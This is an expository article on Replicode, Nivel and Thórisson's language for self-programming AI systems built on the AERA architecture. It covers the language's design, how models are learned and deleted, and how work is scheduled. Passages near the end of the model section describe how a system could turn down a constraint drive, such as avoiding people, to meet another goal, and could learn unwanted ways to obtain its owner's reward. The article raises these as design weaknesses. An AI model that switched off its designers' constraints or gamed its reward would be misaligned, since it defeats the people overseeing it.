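# Replicode: Nivel and Thórisson's Programming Language for Self-Constructing AI Systems

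## Why Nivel and Thórisson made a new programming language

Replicode is a programming language for artificial intelligence systems that write, test and delete most of their own code while they run. Eric Nivel and Kristinn R. Thórisson developed it at Reykjavik University and published the full specification in *Replicode* (2013), with contributions from Nathaniel Thurston and Yngvi Bjornsson. Funding came from Rannís, the Icelandic research fund, and from HUMANOBS, a European Union project on humanoids that learn social and communicative skills by observation.

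People can read and write Replicode as text. A compiler turns the text into a compact form, and the language's runtime, which Nivel and Thórisson call the executive, runs that form on many tiny virtual machines that share a memory. They designed the language for an AI architecture called AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. According to the project's introductory page, OpenAERA's *Replicode*, AERA consists partly of Replicode and partly of C++, and Replicode is implemented in C++. The page describes Replicode as the work of a very small team, neither fully implemented nor fully explored.

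Replicode had a predecessor called Ikon Flux, whose development began in 1998. Nivel and Thórisson's 2009 paper *Self-Programming* presented it as a language and an executive that make it easier for programs to rewrite other programs. Ikon Flux already had much of what is in Replicode: short programs that all run in parallel and react to patterns, an executive that records its own operations, and numerical values that control which objects take part in the computation.

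Ikon Flux had one field test, in 2005, when a system called Loki ran the stage machinery for *Roma Amor*, a play at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie in Paris. Loki ran for 20 days in all, supervised in rehearsal and unsupervised in live shows, with about 300,000 objects in memory on average. Nivel and Thórisson report that it controlled the machinery reliably and in real time, but nobody formally evaluated it because money and time were short. They had also prevented Loki from modifying much of its hand-written starting code, including its basic motivations. The test is therefore decent evidence that such a system can run at scale on ordinary computers, but weak evidence that it can program itself.

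In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) scored nine AI architectures for their potential to support autonomy. Ikon Flux scored highest, with 17 points out of 20, against 15 for the runners-up. They conceded that demonstrations of learning were lacking and called the score indicative. The ranking deserves little weight, since Thórisson had co-written the 2009 paper on Ikon Flux and the nine architectures had no common test. The review is more useful for recording that Ikon Flux was one of the main influences on AERA.

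### The argument for a simpler language

Nivel and Thórisson explain the reasoning behind Replicode in a 2013 conference paper, *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems*. They begin with existential autonomy, their term for a system's ability to act without explicit help from a human teacher or from its designer. Their 2009 paper gives an example of a system that lacks it. If an alien waved its tentacles in front of a Mars rover's cameras, people on Earth would notice, but the rover would carry on with its mission until engineers uploaded new software.

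Nivel and Thórisson pursue existential autonomy through constructivist development, in which the designer supplies a small starting point and the system does most of the remaining construction itself. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, Thórisson (2009) contrasted this with the usual practice of building AI systems by hand from separate modules. Thórisson had spent a decade on a method for building systems that way, and had used it for systems of more than 80 modules. According to Thórisson, the architecture could not grow because the modules depended on particular data formats and on relations a programmer had laid down in advance.

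The 2013 argument for a new language then runs as follows.

1. A system with existential autonomy will meet situations that nobody foresaw. It must therefore change its own cognitive structures in ways that nobody planned, which means that it must program itself.
2. People designed all the mainstream programming languages for human minds, and the meaning of code in those languages is too complex for a machine that has barely begun to learn.
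3. A machine able to program itself in such a language would already need the intelligence that the project is trying to create.
4. A self-programming system therefore needs a much simpler language.

Most of the detail behind step 2 is in the 2009 paper. Nivel and Thórisson argue that to work out what a piece of C++ is for, a program would have to evaluate the low-level machine code against a formal model of the hardware, the operating system and the libraries, and no such model exists. They also say the program could not recover the programmer's objects and functions by reading the computer's memory, because compilation does not preserve them in a recognisable form. Thórisson adds that richer syntax brings richer meanings, which take a more intelligent system to inspect, and that past some point a simple system cannot get started at all. OpenAERA describes the aim as a bar "low enough for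 bootstrapping" that still leaves room for growth.

Nivel and Thórisson prefer a system that makes partial models of itself and corrects them from experience, although this doesn't guarantee that its choices are the best ones. They reject the alternative of letting a system rewrite itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such a proof needs a complete set of axioms for both the problem and the machine, and modern computers are too complicated and change too fast for anyone to supply them.

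Gary Drescher described an earlier constructivist system in the 1991 book *Made-Up Minds*, and Nivel and Thórisson acknowledge the resemblance. They give three reasons for not building on it. Drescher's design does not require the system to record its own operations, so the system cannot model itself. The design also assumes unlimited computing resources, so it has no way to cope when they run short. Finally, its mechanism for controlling schemas, the units in which it holds its knowledge, does not suit parallel operation in real time. Nivel and Thórisson spend only a few sentences on these reasons and do not ask whether Drescher's design could be repaired, but the three complaints accurately reflect what they wanted from their own language.

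### Language models as a counterexample

Step 3 has not held up well. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories, and they write it in the languages that people use. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported figures from the prospectus that the AI company Anthropic filed before its stock market listing. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. The 90% is hard to interpret exactly because the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code went into use without human edits, but even a much lower share would show that a machine can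 program very well in languages made for people.

Claude also works on AI research. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

This is a problem for the 2013 argument. Step 3 is false unless Claude counts as a solution to "the AI problem", and if Claude does count, its makers solved the problem without a new programming language. Language models also weaken the 2009 worry about formal models of the machine. They learned what code does from examples and can run a program to find out whether it works, which is rather close to the experimental approach that Nivel and Thórisson recommended over proof.

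A defender of Replicode could reply that the difficulty of a language might matter a great deal to a system that starts with little knowledge. Nivel and Thórisson don't make this argument in their 2013 paper, but it can be inferred from the paper's aims. Language models learned to program from a vast stock of human code before anyone used them. A Replicode system has no such stock. It starts from a small amount of initial knowledge, which Thórisson (2017) calls a "seed" in *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, and it has to grow while it is already operating.

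Claude also differs from a Replicode system in that most of the code it writes is not part of it, whereas the code that a Replicode system writes is its knowledge. Montoro reports that Anthropic describes a loop in which each version of Claude helps make the next by running experiments, preparing training data and carrying out evaluations. That loop runs from one version to the next with people in charge, while Nivel and Thórisson want a loop inside a single running system.

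The reply has some force, but it supports only the narrower claim that a system with almost no prior knowledge may learn to program itself more easily in a simple language. Nivel and Thórisson had concluded that no language aimed at humans is a suitable foundation for a system capable of cognitive growth. Only the performance of systems that grow from small seeds can settle whether the narrower claim is true.

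### A dispute about autonomy

Antonio Chella of the University of Palermo objected to the goal rather than to the language. Chella criticized the 2012 review, in which Thórisson and Helgasson defined autonomous systems as ones that perform tasks amid unforeseen variation, and that learn and adapt to better achieve their high-level goals. This definition is close to existential autonomy, though Chella was writing before the 2013 paper appeared. In the commentaries that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) edited under the review's title, *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Chella called the definition a "smart shortcut", arguing that designers put rules of thumb into a system, label them as cognitive modules, and learn nothing about what autonomy is.

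Chella argued that a seriously autonomous agent needs a body and must use it to interact closely with its surroundings over a long period. One example was a starfish-shaped robot that moves at random, builds a model of its own body from the results, and revises the model after damage. Chella's alternative definition describes an autonomous agent as one that changes its internal structure, and perhaps its shape, through this interaction.

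Thórisson and Helgasson answered that embodiment was "the least of our interests". They saw no reason to think that intelligence needs a particular kind of body or environment, and noted that an agent's development through contact with the world depends on learning as well as on a body. The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Nivel and Thórisson did want a system that changes its internal structure as a result of experience, and Chella admitted that insects are not good candidates for autonomy even though they are superbly embodied. But Chella lacked evidence that a system without the right kind of body must fail. Chella's complaint about labels was stronger, since a definition of autonomy cannot show that any system has it.

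### What the language had to provide

Designers who don't know in advance what a system will have to learn can't give it a separate format for each kind of knowledge. Nivel and Thórisson therefore require a uniform representation, and in Replicode all knowledge takes the form of small executable models. The models have to be small because the system must catch a faulty one before building on it. A large algorithm covers many situations at once, which makes it slow and difficult to check against reality. The system must also be able to add and remove models quickly, whatever they are about.

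Thórisson had proposed "peewee" granularity, in which a system is made of hundreds of thousands of components, none larger than a short C++ function. Thórisson admitted to not knowing whether self-construction needs components that small or would also work with larger ones.

Learning also has to continue while the system acts. A controller must predict how the things it controls will behave, and it cannot suspend its goals while it does so. The language therefore has to support prediction and the pursuit of goals at the same time, and make new knowledge usable immediately. Nivel and Thórisson also insist that the same model serve both purposes, because only predictions test knowledge cleanly. A plan may fail because it was a poor choice, even if the knowledge behind it was sound.

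The remaining requirements address the complaints about Drescher. Reflectivity means that the executive records every operation in memory, where the system can treat the record like any other observation and so learn about its own workings. Adaptation to scarce resources means that the system can prioritize according to the time and processing power available. This adaptation depends on reflectivity, because a system needs records of its performance before it can learn which settings improve that performance.

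### The basic objects

The basic unit of knowledge in Replicode is the fact. A fact records that something is true during a time interval, measured in microseconds, and has a confidence value between 0 and 1. Nivel and Thórisson warn that this value estimates certainty and is not a probability. A robot might store, with confidence 0.9, the fact that a cup was on the table during a certain second. A counterpart object records the absence of a fact. The system does not edit a fact after producing it, so if the cup moves, a new fact enters memory.

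A goal points to a fact that the system should bring about within a given time interval. A prediction points to a fact that the system expects, and the executive uses the interval to determine when to look for evidence.

Programs and models are the parts that run. A program consists of patterns, conditions and instructions for making new objects. When objects in memory match the patterns and meet the conditions, the program makes the new ones. It keeps no data of its own between runs. A model has two patterns, a left side and a right side. When a fact matches the left side, the model makes a prediction in the form of the right side. When a goal matches the right side, the model produces a sub-goal in the form of the left. For example, if the left side describes the command to close a robot's hand around a cup and the right side describes the cup in the hand, the model can predict the result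 of the command and also propose the command as a way to get the cup.

A Replicode system's goals derive from drives, which are top-level goals that the programmer fixes and the system injects repeatedly. The system can switch off a less important drive when resources run low, if it has the knowledge to do so, but it cannot write its own. Whether this limits its autonomy is disputed. Cristiano Castelfranchi, another commentator in the collection that Duch and colleagues edited, treated "goal autonomy" as crucial: an autonomous system follows its own internal motives and does not merely execute orders from outside. A Replicode system's top-level goals do not meet that standard, however freely it chooses its sub-goals. Thórisson compares drives with the urges to survive and reproduce that evolution gave to living things, and holds the designer responsible for making them serve the machine's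 purpose. On this view, a system is no less autonomous because its drives came from outside.

Memory consists of groups of related objects. A program can normally react only to objects in its own group, though an object may belong to several groups. Three control values affect how each object takes part in the computation. Saliency determines whether the object can serve as an input, activation determines whether a piece of code can run, and resilience determines how long the object stays in memory. Each group has thresholds for saliency and activation. An object below the saliency threshold still exists, but no code in the group can react to it.

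Replicode lacks some tools that C++ and Python programmers are used to. It has no explicit loops over the objects in memory, because code runs only in reaction to what appears there. It has no "and" operator, so a programmer who needs two conditions to hold together puts both patterns into one set. It has no "or" operator either. If a robot should stop for a red light or a shout, one program handles the light and another handles the shout. The result is many very short programs. Nivel and Thórisson intended this because a program's code is an object that other programs can inspect, and short code is easier to understand.

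## How a Replicode system reasons with its models and changes them

A Replicode model has one input and one output, so almost anything a system does takes several models working together. Nivel and Thórisson illustrate this in the specification with lift_hand, a command that moves a robot's hand by a given distance. They use symbols for the positions, and the numbers here are invented.

The example has three parts. The first is a model of movement, with the command on its left side and the hand's new position on its right. It contains equations, called guards, that calculate the missing values. In the forward direction, the new position is the old position plus the distance, and the hand gets there one sampling period (a length of time set by the programmer) after the command. In the backward direction, the distance is the new position minus the old one.

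The command does not contain the old position, so a composite state supplies it. A composite state is a set of facts that must all hold at the same time. Here the facts are that some object is a hand and that it is at a certain position. The last part is a requirement, a model that predicts whether another model will work. Its left side is the composite state, and its right side is the successful use of the movement model.

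Suppose the hand is at 10 and the system's goal is for it to be at 25. The goal matches the right side of the movement model. Before the model can act, the executive needs a prediction that the model will succeed, so it sets a sub-goal of finding out where the hand is. A reading of 10 completes the composite state. The requirement then predicts success and passes the 10 to the movement model, whose backward guards compute 25 − 10 = 15. The result is the command "move 15", timed one sampling period before the goal is due. Without the 10, the distance would be blank, and commands with blank values never reach the motors.

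The motor may not carry out a command exactly, so its software, or a helper program, reports what the motor actually did. This report matches the left side of the movement model. If the motor moved the hand by 15, the model predicts a position of 25 one sampling period later. If the motor moved it by only 12, the model predicts 22, and the system can tell in advance that it will miss its goal.

The system can also use models to make assumptions about what caused an event. If the hand appears at 25 and the system was not trying to put it there, it can use the movement model to assume that someone gave the command.

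### Weak and strong requirements

The requirement in this example is weak, meaning it predicts that another model will succeed, whereas a strong requirement predicts that the other model will fail. These names are confusing, and the specification adds to the confusion by stating that a model will fail without its strong requirement, which seems to contradict the definition. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), a longer account of AERA, uses the clearer terms positive and negative pre-conditions.

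A model with no requirements can always run. If it has only weak ones, at least one must predict success. If it has only strong ones, none of them may predict failure. When both kinds have made predictions, the prediction with the highest confidence determines whether the model can run.

A blocked model still makes its prediction, but the executive hides the prediction from all other code and checks it against the outcome. The system uses this check to determine whether a strong requirement correctly blocked the model.

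### How confidence falls along a chain

Models often feed one another, and errors can build up along the way. Replicode deals with this through a simple rule:

confidence of the output = confidence of the input × success rate of the model

A model's success rate is the number of correct predictions it has made divided by the total number it has made. A sensor reading has a confidence of 1. If it passes through three models that are each right 80% of the time, the final prediction has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. A fourth such model lowers it to 0.41.

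The executive also uses this confidence as the saliency of the prediction. In a group with a saliency threshold of 0.5, code can therefore react to the third prediction but not to the fourth. The same rule applies to sub-goals, so a long plan produces motor commands only if its models are very reliable. If each model has a success rate of 0.95, a chain can have up to 13 models and keep its confidence above 0.5.

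This is a simple way to stop a system from following long trains of doubtful reasoning. It has a drawback that Nivel and Thórisson do not discuss. They want models to be small, but smaller models mean more steps between a sensor and a conclusion, and every imperfect step lowers confidence in the conclusion.

A composite state takes the lowest confidence among its facts. A composite state of five facts at 0.8 therefore has a confidence of 0.8, whereas a chain of five models at 0.8 gives 0.33.

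### Programs that write programs

Replicode programs can produce other programs in two ways. One is to fill in a template. In an example from the specification, a program has to record the last known position of a ball. Programs keep no data between runs, so this one carries the position in its code. When the ball moves, the program records the new position, creates a copy of itself with that position written into it, and has the executive delete the original.

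The other way is to write new code from scratch. A program can contain the full text of a second program, with a backslash in front of any expression that should not be evaluated until the second program runs. In one example from the specification, a program reads an object's position and writes a second program that adds that position to the positions of other objects.

Neither example involves learning, because a person decided beforehand what the first program would write. In their conference paper, Nivel and Thórisson call programs "mere infrastructure constructs". A system's knowledge is in its models, so the interesting kind of self-programming produces new models.

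### How the system learns new models

The specification contradicts itself about where new models come from. Under section 6.3, the programmer must supply a learning component as an extension of the executive, but section 6.4 describes three built-in components, called targeted pattern extractors, that create new models. The later account of AERA also includes extractors, so section 6.4 is the better guide to what the team built.

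Three kinds of event set off an extractor:

- The system achieves a goal that no model predicted it would achieve.
- A prediction fails, and no model predicted the failure.
- A known state changes, and no model predicted the change.

The extractor then searches a short record of recent inputs for a cause. For goals and predictions, it considers only inputs that share at least one value with the goal or prediction, and it discards those that existing models have already used. It works backwards from the most recent input. When it finds a plausible cause, it looks for other facts that held at the same time and combines them into a composite state. The cause becomes the left side of a new model, and the event to be explained becomes the right side. For a state change, the extractor produces two models, one for the cause of the new state and a weak requirement that the old state come first.

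The extractor also replaces particular values with variables and looks for equations to connect them. If it can't work out a value, it can build a requirement from an older input to supply that value, much as the requirement in the lift_hand example supplies the old position. It deletes any model whose predictions have no deadline, because nobody could check them.

This process relies on the heuristic that earlier events cause later ones. Nivel and Thórisson report that it found real causes in their pilot tests, but they admit it also leads to "the construction of many faulty models". Nivel and colleagues describe the process as "much closer to guessing than to proving".

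A guess can go wrong, as in this invented example. The hand is at 10, the system sends "move 15", and the movement model predicts 25. When the deadline comes, the hand is still at 10. Just before the command, a clamp had closed on the hand and then a fly had landed on it. The extractor starts with the fly and writes a strong requirement saying that the movement model fails when there is a fly on the hand. It then writes another about the clamp. The requirement about the clamp is correct, but the fly did not cause the failure.

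Experience is supposed to correct this mistake. The next time a fly lands on a free hand, the original weak requirement predicts success and the fly requirement predicts failure. If the prediction of success has higher confidence, the hand moves and confidence in the fly requirement falls. But if the prediction of failure has higher confidence, the movement model sends no command. Under the specification's rules, the system can then adopt a new sub-goal of getting rid of the fly. It might shoo the fly away, lift its hand, and never discover that the fly was harmless. Silent predictions can help correct the mistake only if something else sends the command while the fly is there.

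This looks like a gap in the design. OpenAERA publishes a table of functions with the current code. One entry, "goal actions to test conflicting weak and strong requirements", sounds like the remedy, but it has no tick to show that anyone has demonstrated or documented it. The table has ticks for learning from state changes and for learning strong requirements when a predicted fact fails to appear, but not for learning from the unexpected achievement of a goal fact.

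A model can also predict well without describing a cause. Street lamps come on shortly before dark, so a model with lamps on its left side and darkness on its right would have a high success rate. A system with darkness as its goal would then try switching on the lamps. OpenAERA's page on causation describes AERA as learning causal models "through performing experiments", and an experiment would expose the error here. If the system switches on the lamps at noon, the prediction of darkness fails and the model's success rate falls. The extractor uses only the order of events, so the error can't be corrected until the system acts on the model.

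### How the system generalizes

Requirements also help a system work out which details matter. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system learning which buses go to Reykjavik University. Its first model is far too broad, since it predicts that any bus will go there, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate.

The system then sees two yellow buses on line 19 reach the university. After the first, it writes a pre-condition containing that bus's exact colour, number and plate. The second bus has a different plate, so the system writes a more general pre-condition in which the plate can be anything. The two versions compete, and the system eventually drops the one that performs worse.

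The system learns from failures in a similar way, but the resulting rule may also exclude cases that succeed. When yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 turn out to go elsewhere, the system forms a negative pre-condition that covers all yellow buses, including those on line 19. It then detects that the new rule covers cases known to succeed, and writes another model to hold it back. One simple fact about buses has now produced quite a few models, most of which the system will have to delete.

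### How the system revises and deletes models

A model's success rate also serves as its activation. When the rate falls to or below the threshold of the model's group, the model stops running normally. On its own, it could then never make the correct predictions needed to raise its success rate again. Replicode therefore pairs each group of models with a secondary group. A demoted model moves to the secondary group, where it produces no sub-goals and makes only silent predictions. It returns to the primary group if its success rate recovers, but the executive deletes it if the rate falls below a second, lower threshold.

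The executive keeps a blacklist of failed models so that the extractors do not keep reinventing them. The specification describes no way to remove a model from the list, so the extractors could not again propose a model that was wrong in one environment but might be right in another.

Nivel and Thórisson use the term "strong model" for a model with a long record of success. The term is unrelated to strong requirements. The executive never deletes strong models, because when a reliable model starts failing, the circumstances have probably changed and may change back. For example, a robot that has learned to walk on carpet should not forget how after a week on ice.

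The system is also slow to demote a model with a long record. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a model has been right 90 times in 100. If the world changes and the model is wrong every time from then on, its success rate falls to 0.5 only after 80 failures (90 ÷ 180), and the system keeps acting on its bad predictions until then.

The specification solves this by shortening the record. The programmer chooses a success rate and a number of trials, for example 0.9 and 100. When a model reaches both, the executive marks it as strong and resets its record to one success in one trial. A single failure then lowers its success rate to 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, which is enough to demote the model.

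Even a good model can be demoted this way through bad luck. If a model is right 90% of the time and its failures are independent, its success rate has about a one in nine chance of falling to 0.5 at some point after the reset. But the penalty is mild, because the model is safe from deletion, and if its first failure demoted it, one correct silent prediction raises its success rate to two out of three and brings it back.

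The reset is less effective for models that take longer to qualify. If a model reaches the required success rate only after 130 trials, the executive subtracts 100 and leaves it with 30 successes in 30 trials. Demoting the model then takes 30 straight failures.

Nivel and colleagues later changed the formula in AERA, which rates a model by its reliability, the number of successes divided by the number of trials plus one. A model that has been right once in one trial now scores 0.5 instead of 1, so early luck counts for less. The change barely reduces inertia, since the model with 90 successes in 100 trials would still need 79 straight failures to reach 0.5. To address inertia, AERA uses a separate, temporary score based on a fixed number of trials.

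### What the system cannot rewrite

A Replicode system can add and delete models, but it can't change the executive, which contains the rules for matching patterns, calculating confidence, extracting models and judging predictions. The meanings of basic operators such as addition are also fixed while the system runs, though programmers can add new operators beforehand.

This limits self-improvement. OpenAERA's introductory page, *Welcome to AERA*, says that the architecture achieves "bounded recursive self-improvement". The improvement is recursive in one sense, because better models lead to better plans, which direct the system's attention to more useful events, from which it can learn better models. But however much experience a system has, it still learns by the same method, guessing at causes by looking at what came first.

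The executive also contains knowledge about the world that programmers built in. In the 2013 version of AERA, the extractors choose their equations from a short list of linear templates. One of these computes a new value by adding a rate multiplied by the elapsed time to an old value, which is what a system needs to predict a moving object. Building this in is sensible, but it means that programmers supply more than the innate knowledge and drives that OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as the only knowledge they give to a system.

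The drives are fixed for a different reason. Nivel and colleagues don't let a system rewrite how it manages its motivations, because it might then escape its designers' constraints. In the specification, each drive also has one top-level model, which links it to something the system can observe, and no requirement may control that model. The system therefore can't learn a rule that blocks the connection between a drive and the rest of its knowledge.

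These measures guarantee that the content of a drive stays as the programmer wrote it, but the system can still switch a drive off by lowering its saliency. The specification also suggests raising the activation threshold of the group that contains the drives' injectors, the programs that keep putting the drives into memory. This would stop some drives from being put there.

This matters most when a drive is a constraint, which Nivel and colleagues allow. Suppose a robot has one drive to deliver parcels and another to stay away from people. If the robot is overloaded and has learned that it delivers more parcels when it ignores the second drive, the specification's rules for changing saliency would not stop it from ignoring that drive. The rules partly protect objects with an infinite lifetime, but they make no exception for drives. The programmer could try to keep the relevant programs and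 models away from the drives, but that protection would come from the particular system's design, not from the language.

Although the drives are fixed, they do not fully determine the system's behaviour. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a drive to "keep operating successfully", which the system could never observe directly. The system might therefore use a top-level model in which a reward from the owner is evidence of success. It could then learn any way of getting the reward, including ways the owner would not like.

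A programmer who needs a limit to hold at all times would do better to build it into the hardware or the hardware's control software. For example, a controller that caps a motor's speed will keep doing so however the system changes its own drives.

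## How Replicode works against deadlines with limited computing power

A system gains little from good models if it runs them too late. If a robot trying to catch a ball held its hand still while it predicted the ball's path, the hand would fall behind, and if the robot stopped predicting while it planned, the plan would soon be out of date. Nivel and Thórisson therefore want prediction and the pursuit of goals to run at the same time.

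Nivel and colleagues add that no system has enough computing power to predict everything that might happen around it in time, so it should concentrate on predictions relevant to its goals. To do this, it must keep its goals up to date while it is predicting.

### Time in the language

Each fact has a time interval, specified in microseconds, which is a single instant for a sensor reading. The end of the interval is the deadline for a prediction or a goal. If a robot predicts that a ball will reach its hand between 300 and 350 milliseconds from now, the executive waits until 350 milliseconds have passed and then records a success or a failure.

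Events never repeat with exactly the same timing, so the executive treats two times as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance that the programmer sets. AERA also adjusts the timing in some learned models to the average of the cases it has seen.

Programs can also set conditions on time. Nivel and Thórisson give the example of a program that needs two inputs, the second arriving 10 to 20 time units after the first. If possible first inputs arrive at times 0 and 5, the executive makes a copy of the program for each, and both copies wait for a second input. When one arrives at time 22, the executive kills the copy that has waited since time 0, because a gap of 22 is too long, but the other copy continues because its gap is only 17. If the second input had arrived at time 18, the gaps would have been 18 and 13, and both copies would have produced a result.

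Each program also has a time scope, which limits how long a copy can wait for inputs. Without this limit, copies whose inputs never come could pile up in memory. Replicode also has anti-programs, which run only if nothing matches their pattern during their time scope. A programmer could use one to stop a robot's arm when the motor has sent no signal for 50 milliseconds.

### Testing a plan before acting

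A goal often has several possible sub-goals, and pursuing the wrong one might ruin a different goal or make the original goal impossible to achieve. The executive therefore simulates the effects of sub-goals before committing to any.

The time allowed for this is the simulation horizon. The executive calculates it as a percentage of the time left before the goal's deadline, within a minimum and a maximum. If a robot has 2 seconds to put a cup on a tray and the percentage is 20, the horizon is 400 milliseconds.

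The executive spends the first 200 milliseconds chaining backward from the goal. To put the cup on the tray, the robot must first hold it, which it could do with either hand. In the next 200 milliseconds, the executive assumes the robot has achieved the deepest of these sub-goals and chains forward to predict the effects. The right hand is holding a door open, so using it for the cup would let the door close. At 400 milliseconds the executive chooses the left hand, and the robot has 1.6 seconds left to act.

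If the executive rejects every plan, it starts another simulation. With 1.6 seconds left, the new horizon is 320 milliseconds, and the next is 256 milliseconds. The robot therefore spends less time on each attempt as the deadline approaches, down to the minimum.

When two goals that are still under simulation conflict, the more important one takes priority. A goal's importance is its confidence multiplied by a function of the time left and by the highest confidence among the predictions about whether it will succeed. The specification does not define the function of time.

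The system gives stronger protection to goals it has already committed to. Under the specification's detailed rules, the executive discards any plan that would make one of them fail, however minor the goal. This could be a mistake in an emergency. If the cup were falling and only the right hand could reach it, the robot would let the cup smash to hold the door. AERA has a more sensible rule. It abandons the new plan only if the goal that plan threatens has a higher expected value, which combines urgency and likelihood. AERA also drops a sub-goal if it predicts that a more valuable one will bring about the same result.

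Nivel and Thórisson describe the simulations as strictly internal to the executive, hidden from the rest of the system. This is an odd exception in a language that is supposed to record every operation. A system can learn from whether its chosen plan succeeded, but it has no record of the plans it rejected, so it can't learn that its simulations tend to overlook a certain kind of plan.

Another weakness is that the executive normally decides only when the horizon ends. If the robot suddenly has to move after 150 milliseconds, it may have no tested plan. In *Anytime Bounded Rationality* (2015), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues addressed this kind of problem with a model in which a system keeps revising several courses of action at once, so that it can carry one out whenever it needs to.

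### Measuring delays and reducing the load

The executive also measures whether it is keeping up with its work. In the specification, it has one queue for jobs that should run immediately, such as applying a model to a new fact, and another for jobs that should run at a set time, such as checking a prediction at its deadline. Each queue has its own pool of threads, which are streams of work the computer can run side by side.

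At regular intervals, the executive puts a performance report into memory. For immediate jobs, the report gives the average delay before a thread processed them, so a low number is good. For timed jobs, it gives the average time a thread waited after picking one up, and a high number is good because it means the threads were ready early. The report also includes the previous figures, so that a rise in the delay for immediate jobs, for example from 2 to 9 milliseconds, shows that the system is falling behind.

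There are several ways to reduce the load, and each has a cost:

| Response | Why it saves computing power | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the saliency threshold | Code reacts to fewer goals and predictions | Long plans and uncertain predictions |
| Raise the activation threshold | Fewer models run | Less reliable models, even when they would have been right |
| Shorten the simulation horizon | The executive compares fewer plans | Unfamiliar plans that might have worked better |
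| Shorten the learning horizon | The system proposes fewer new models | Causes that came long before their effects |
| Turn down less important drives | The system has fewer goals to pursue | Whatever those drives were for |
| Delete models that have gone unused for longest (AERA) | The executive has fewer models to match | Knowledge that is useful only on rare occasions |

Even a modest increase in the saliency threshold, from 0.5 to 0.7, cuts the longest possible chain from 13 models to six when each model is right 95% of the time. Turning down a drive carries a further risk, described earlier, because the drive may be one of the designers' constraints.

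The performance reports are ordinary inputs, so a system could in principle learn to manage its own load. It might raise a threshold, see the delay fall, and build a model connecting the two. Nivel and colleagues say this ability works in AERA, but they did not use it in S1, the system they tested. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence that a system can learn to do this well.

An overloaded system may also be slow to adjust. A Replicode program that reacts to a performance report has to wait in the same queue as everything else. If it then requests a higher threshold, the change takes effect only at the end of the group's update period, when the executive averages all the requests it has received. If two programs request 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold becomes 0.7. A programmer can shorten the update period, but the executive then uses more of the scarce computing power on these updates.

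It is better to avoid unnecessary work in the first place. Nivel and Thórisson use a simple rule for this, under which an input deserves attention if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has something in common with a current goal.
- It has something in common with a prediction that the system is checking.
- It shows that a state has changed.

So a robot fetching a cup would attend to the cup's position and to a door that suddenly opens, but not to the colour of the wall. The rule filters out irrelevant inputs but doesn't rank the relevant ones, and a busy system may not have time to process them all.

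### The AERA scheduler

The language specification has only two queues and no formula for deciding which job goes first. In AERA, as Nivel and colleagues described it in December 2013, a job is the processing of one input by one program, and each free thread takes the job with the highest priority. The executive recalculates priorities frequently, so a job can move up or down the list while it waits. The executive can also cancel a job, for example because the job's priority has fallen to zero.

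The calculation starts with urgency:

urgency = 1 − (time left for this input) ÷ (longest time left for any input + U)

U is a positive number that the programmer chooses. It prevents the input with the most distant deadline from having an urgency of zero. The expected value of an input other than a goal is then:

expected value = urgency × likelihood

Likelihood has the same role here as confidence has in the specification. Suppose U is 100 milliseconds and two predictions have deadlines 100 and 900 milliseconds away. Their urgencies are 1 − 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9 and 1 − 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. If their likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.9, their expected values are 0.45 and 0.09. The first prediction is less certain, but its expected value is five times as high because its deadline is much closer.

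The system must also consider whether anything useful would come of processing the input. The priority of a forward-chaining job is therefore:

priority = expected value of the input × utility of the model

The executive calculates a model's utility by taking the highest expected value among the unachieved goals that the model has produced and dividing it by the highest such value for any model, so the most useful model has a utility of 1. Suppose the first prediction goes to a model with a utility of 0.1 and the second to a model with a utility of 1. The jobs' priorities are then 0.045 and 0.09, so the second runs first despite its later deadline.

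In backward chaining, the executive multiplies the expected value of a goal by a utility based on the model's predictions. Predictions therefore influence which goals the system pursues, just as goals influence which predictions it makes. The expected value of a goal also depends on whether the system predicts that the desired state will come about by other means. For example, if someone else is already bringing the cup, the robot has less reason to fetch it.

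The urgency formula has a serious weakness, because it depends on the most distant deadline in the system. If the example had a third input with a deadline 9.9 seconds away, the urgencies of the first two would become 0.99 and 0.91, and their expected values would become about 0.50 and 0.82. The second prediction would then rank above the first, although nothing about either had changed. Any system with a long-term goal would have this problem, and its scheduler would give nearly the same urgency to a deadline in a tenth of a second and one in a whole second.

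The formula and the text also disagree about missed deadlines. The formula gives an input whose deadline has passed the maximum urgency of 1, because it has no time left, but Nivel and colleagues write that a goal's urgency becomes zero when its deadline expires. They presumably intended zero, since there is no point in rushing after the deadline has passed.

A new model that has not yet produced any goals has no expected values from which to calculate its utility. If the executive treats its utility as zero, the model will never make predictions, and the system will never be able to test its reliability. Nivel and colleagues set a minimum value for a similar case, in which an input matches no existing model, but they do not mention one for new models.

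Learning competes for the same computing power. AERA gives priority to learning about predictions that have become less accurate. If a kind of prediction used to come true 90% of the time and now comes true only 60% of the time, the incentive to learn is proportional to the drop of 0.3. Drops below a set threshold don't count. The priority of extracting a new model also declines with time, and the executive eventually cancels the job, so a busy system may never learn why a prediction failed.

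AERA keeps timed jobs on a separate list and runs them on their own threads, so it can check predictions and goals promptly even when the main list is long. But if the system was too busy to process the evidence that a prediction came true, the executive finds no evidence at the deadline and records a failure, which can lower the rating of a good model. Nivel and colleagues recognize that the evidence may have existed, and they attach a likelihood to the conclusion that the event did not happen, but they still count the prediction as a failure.

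### Why this is only soft real-time

Nivel and Thórisson describe Replicode's operation as "(soft) real-time", which means that late responses are undesirable but tolerable. In a hard real-time system, such as a car's airbag controller, a late response is a failure.

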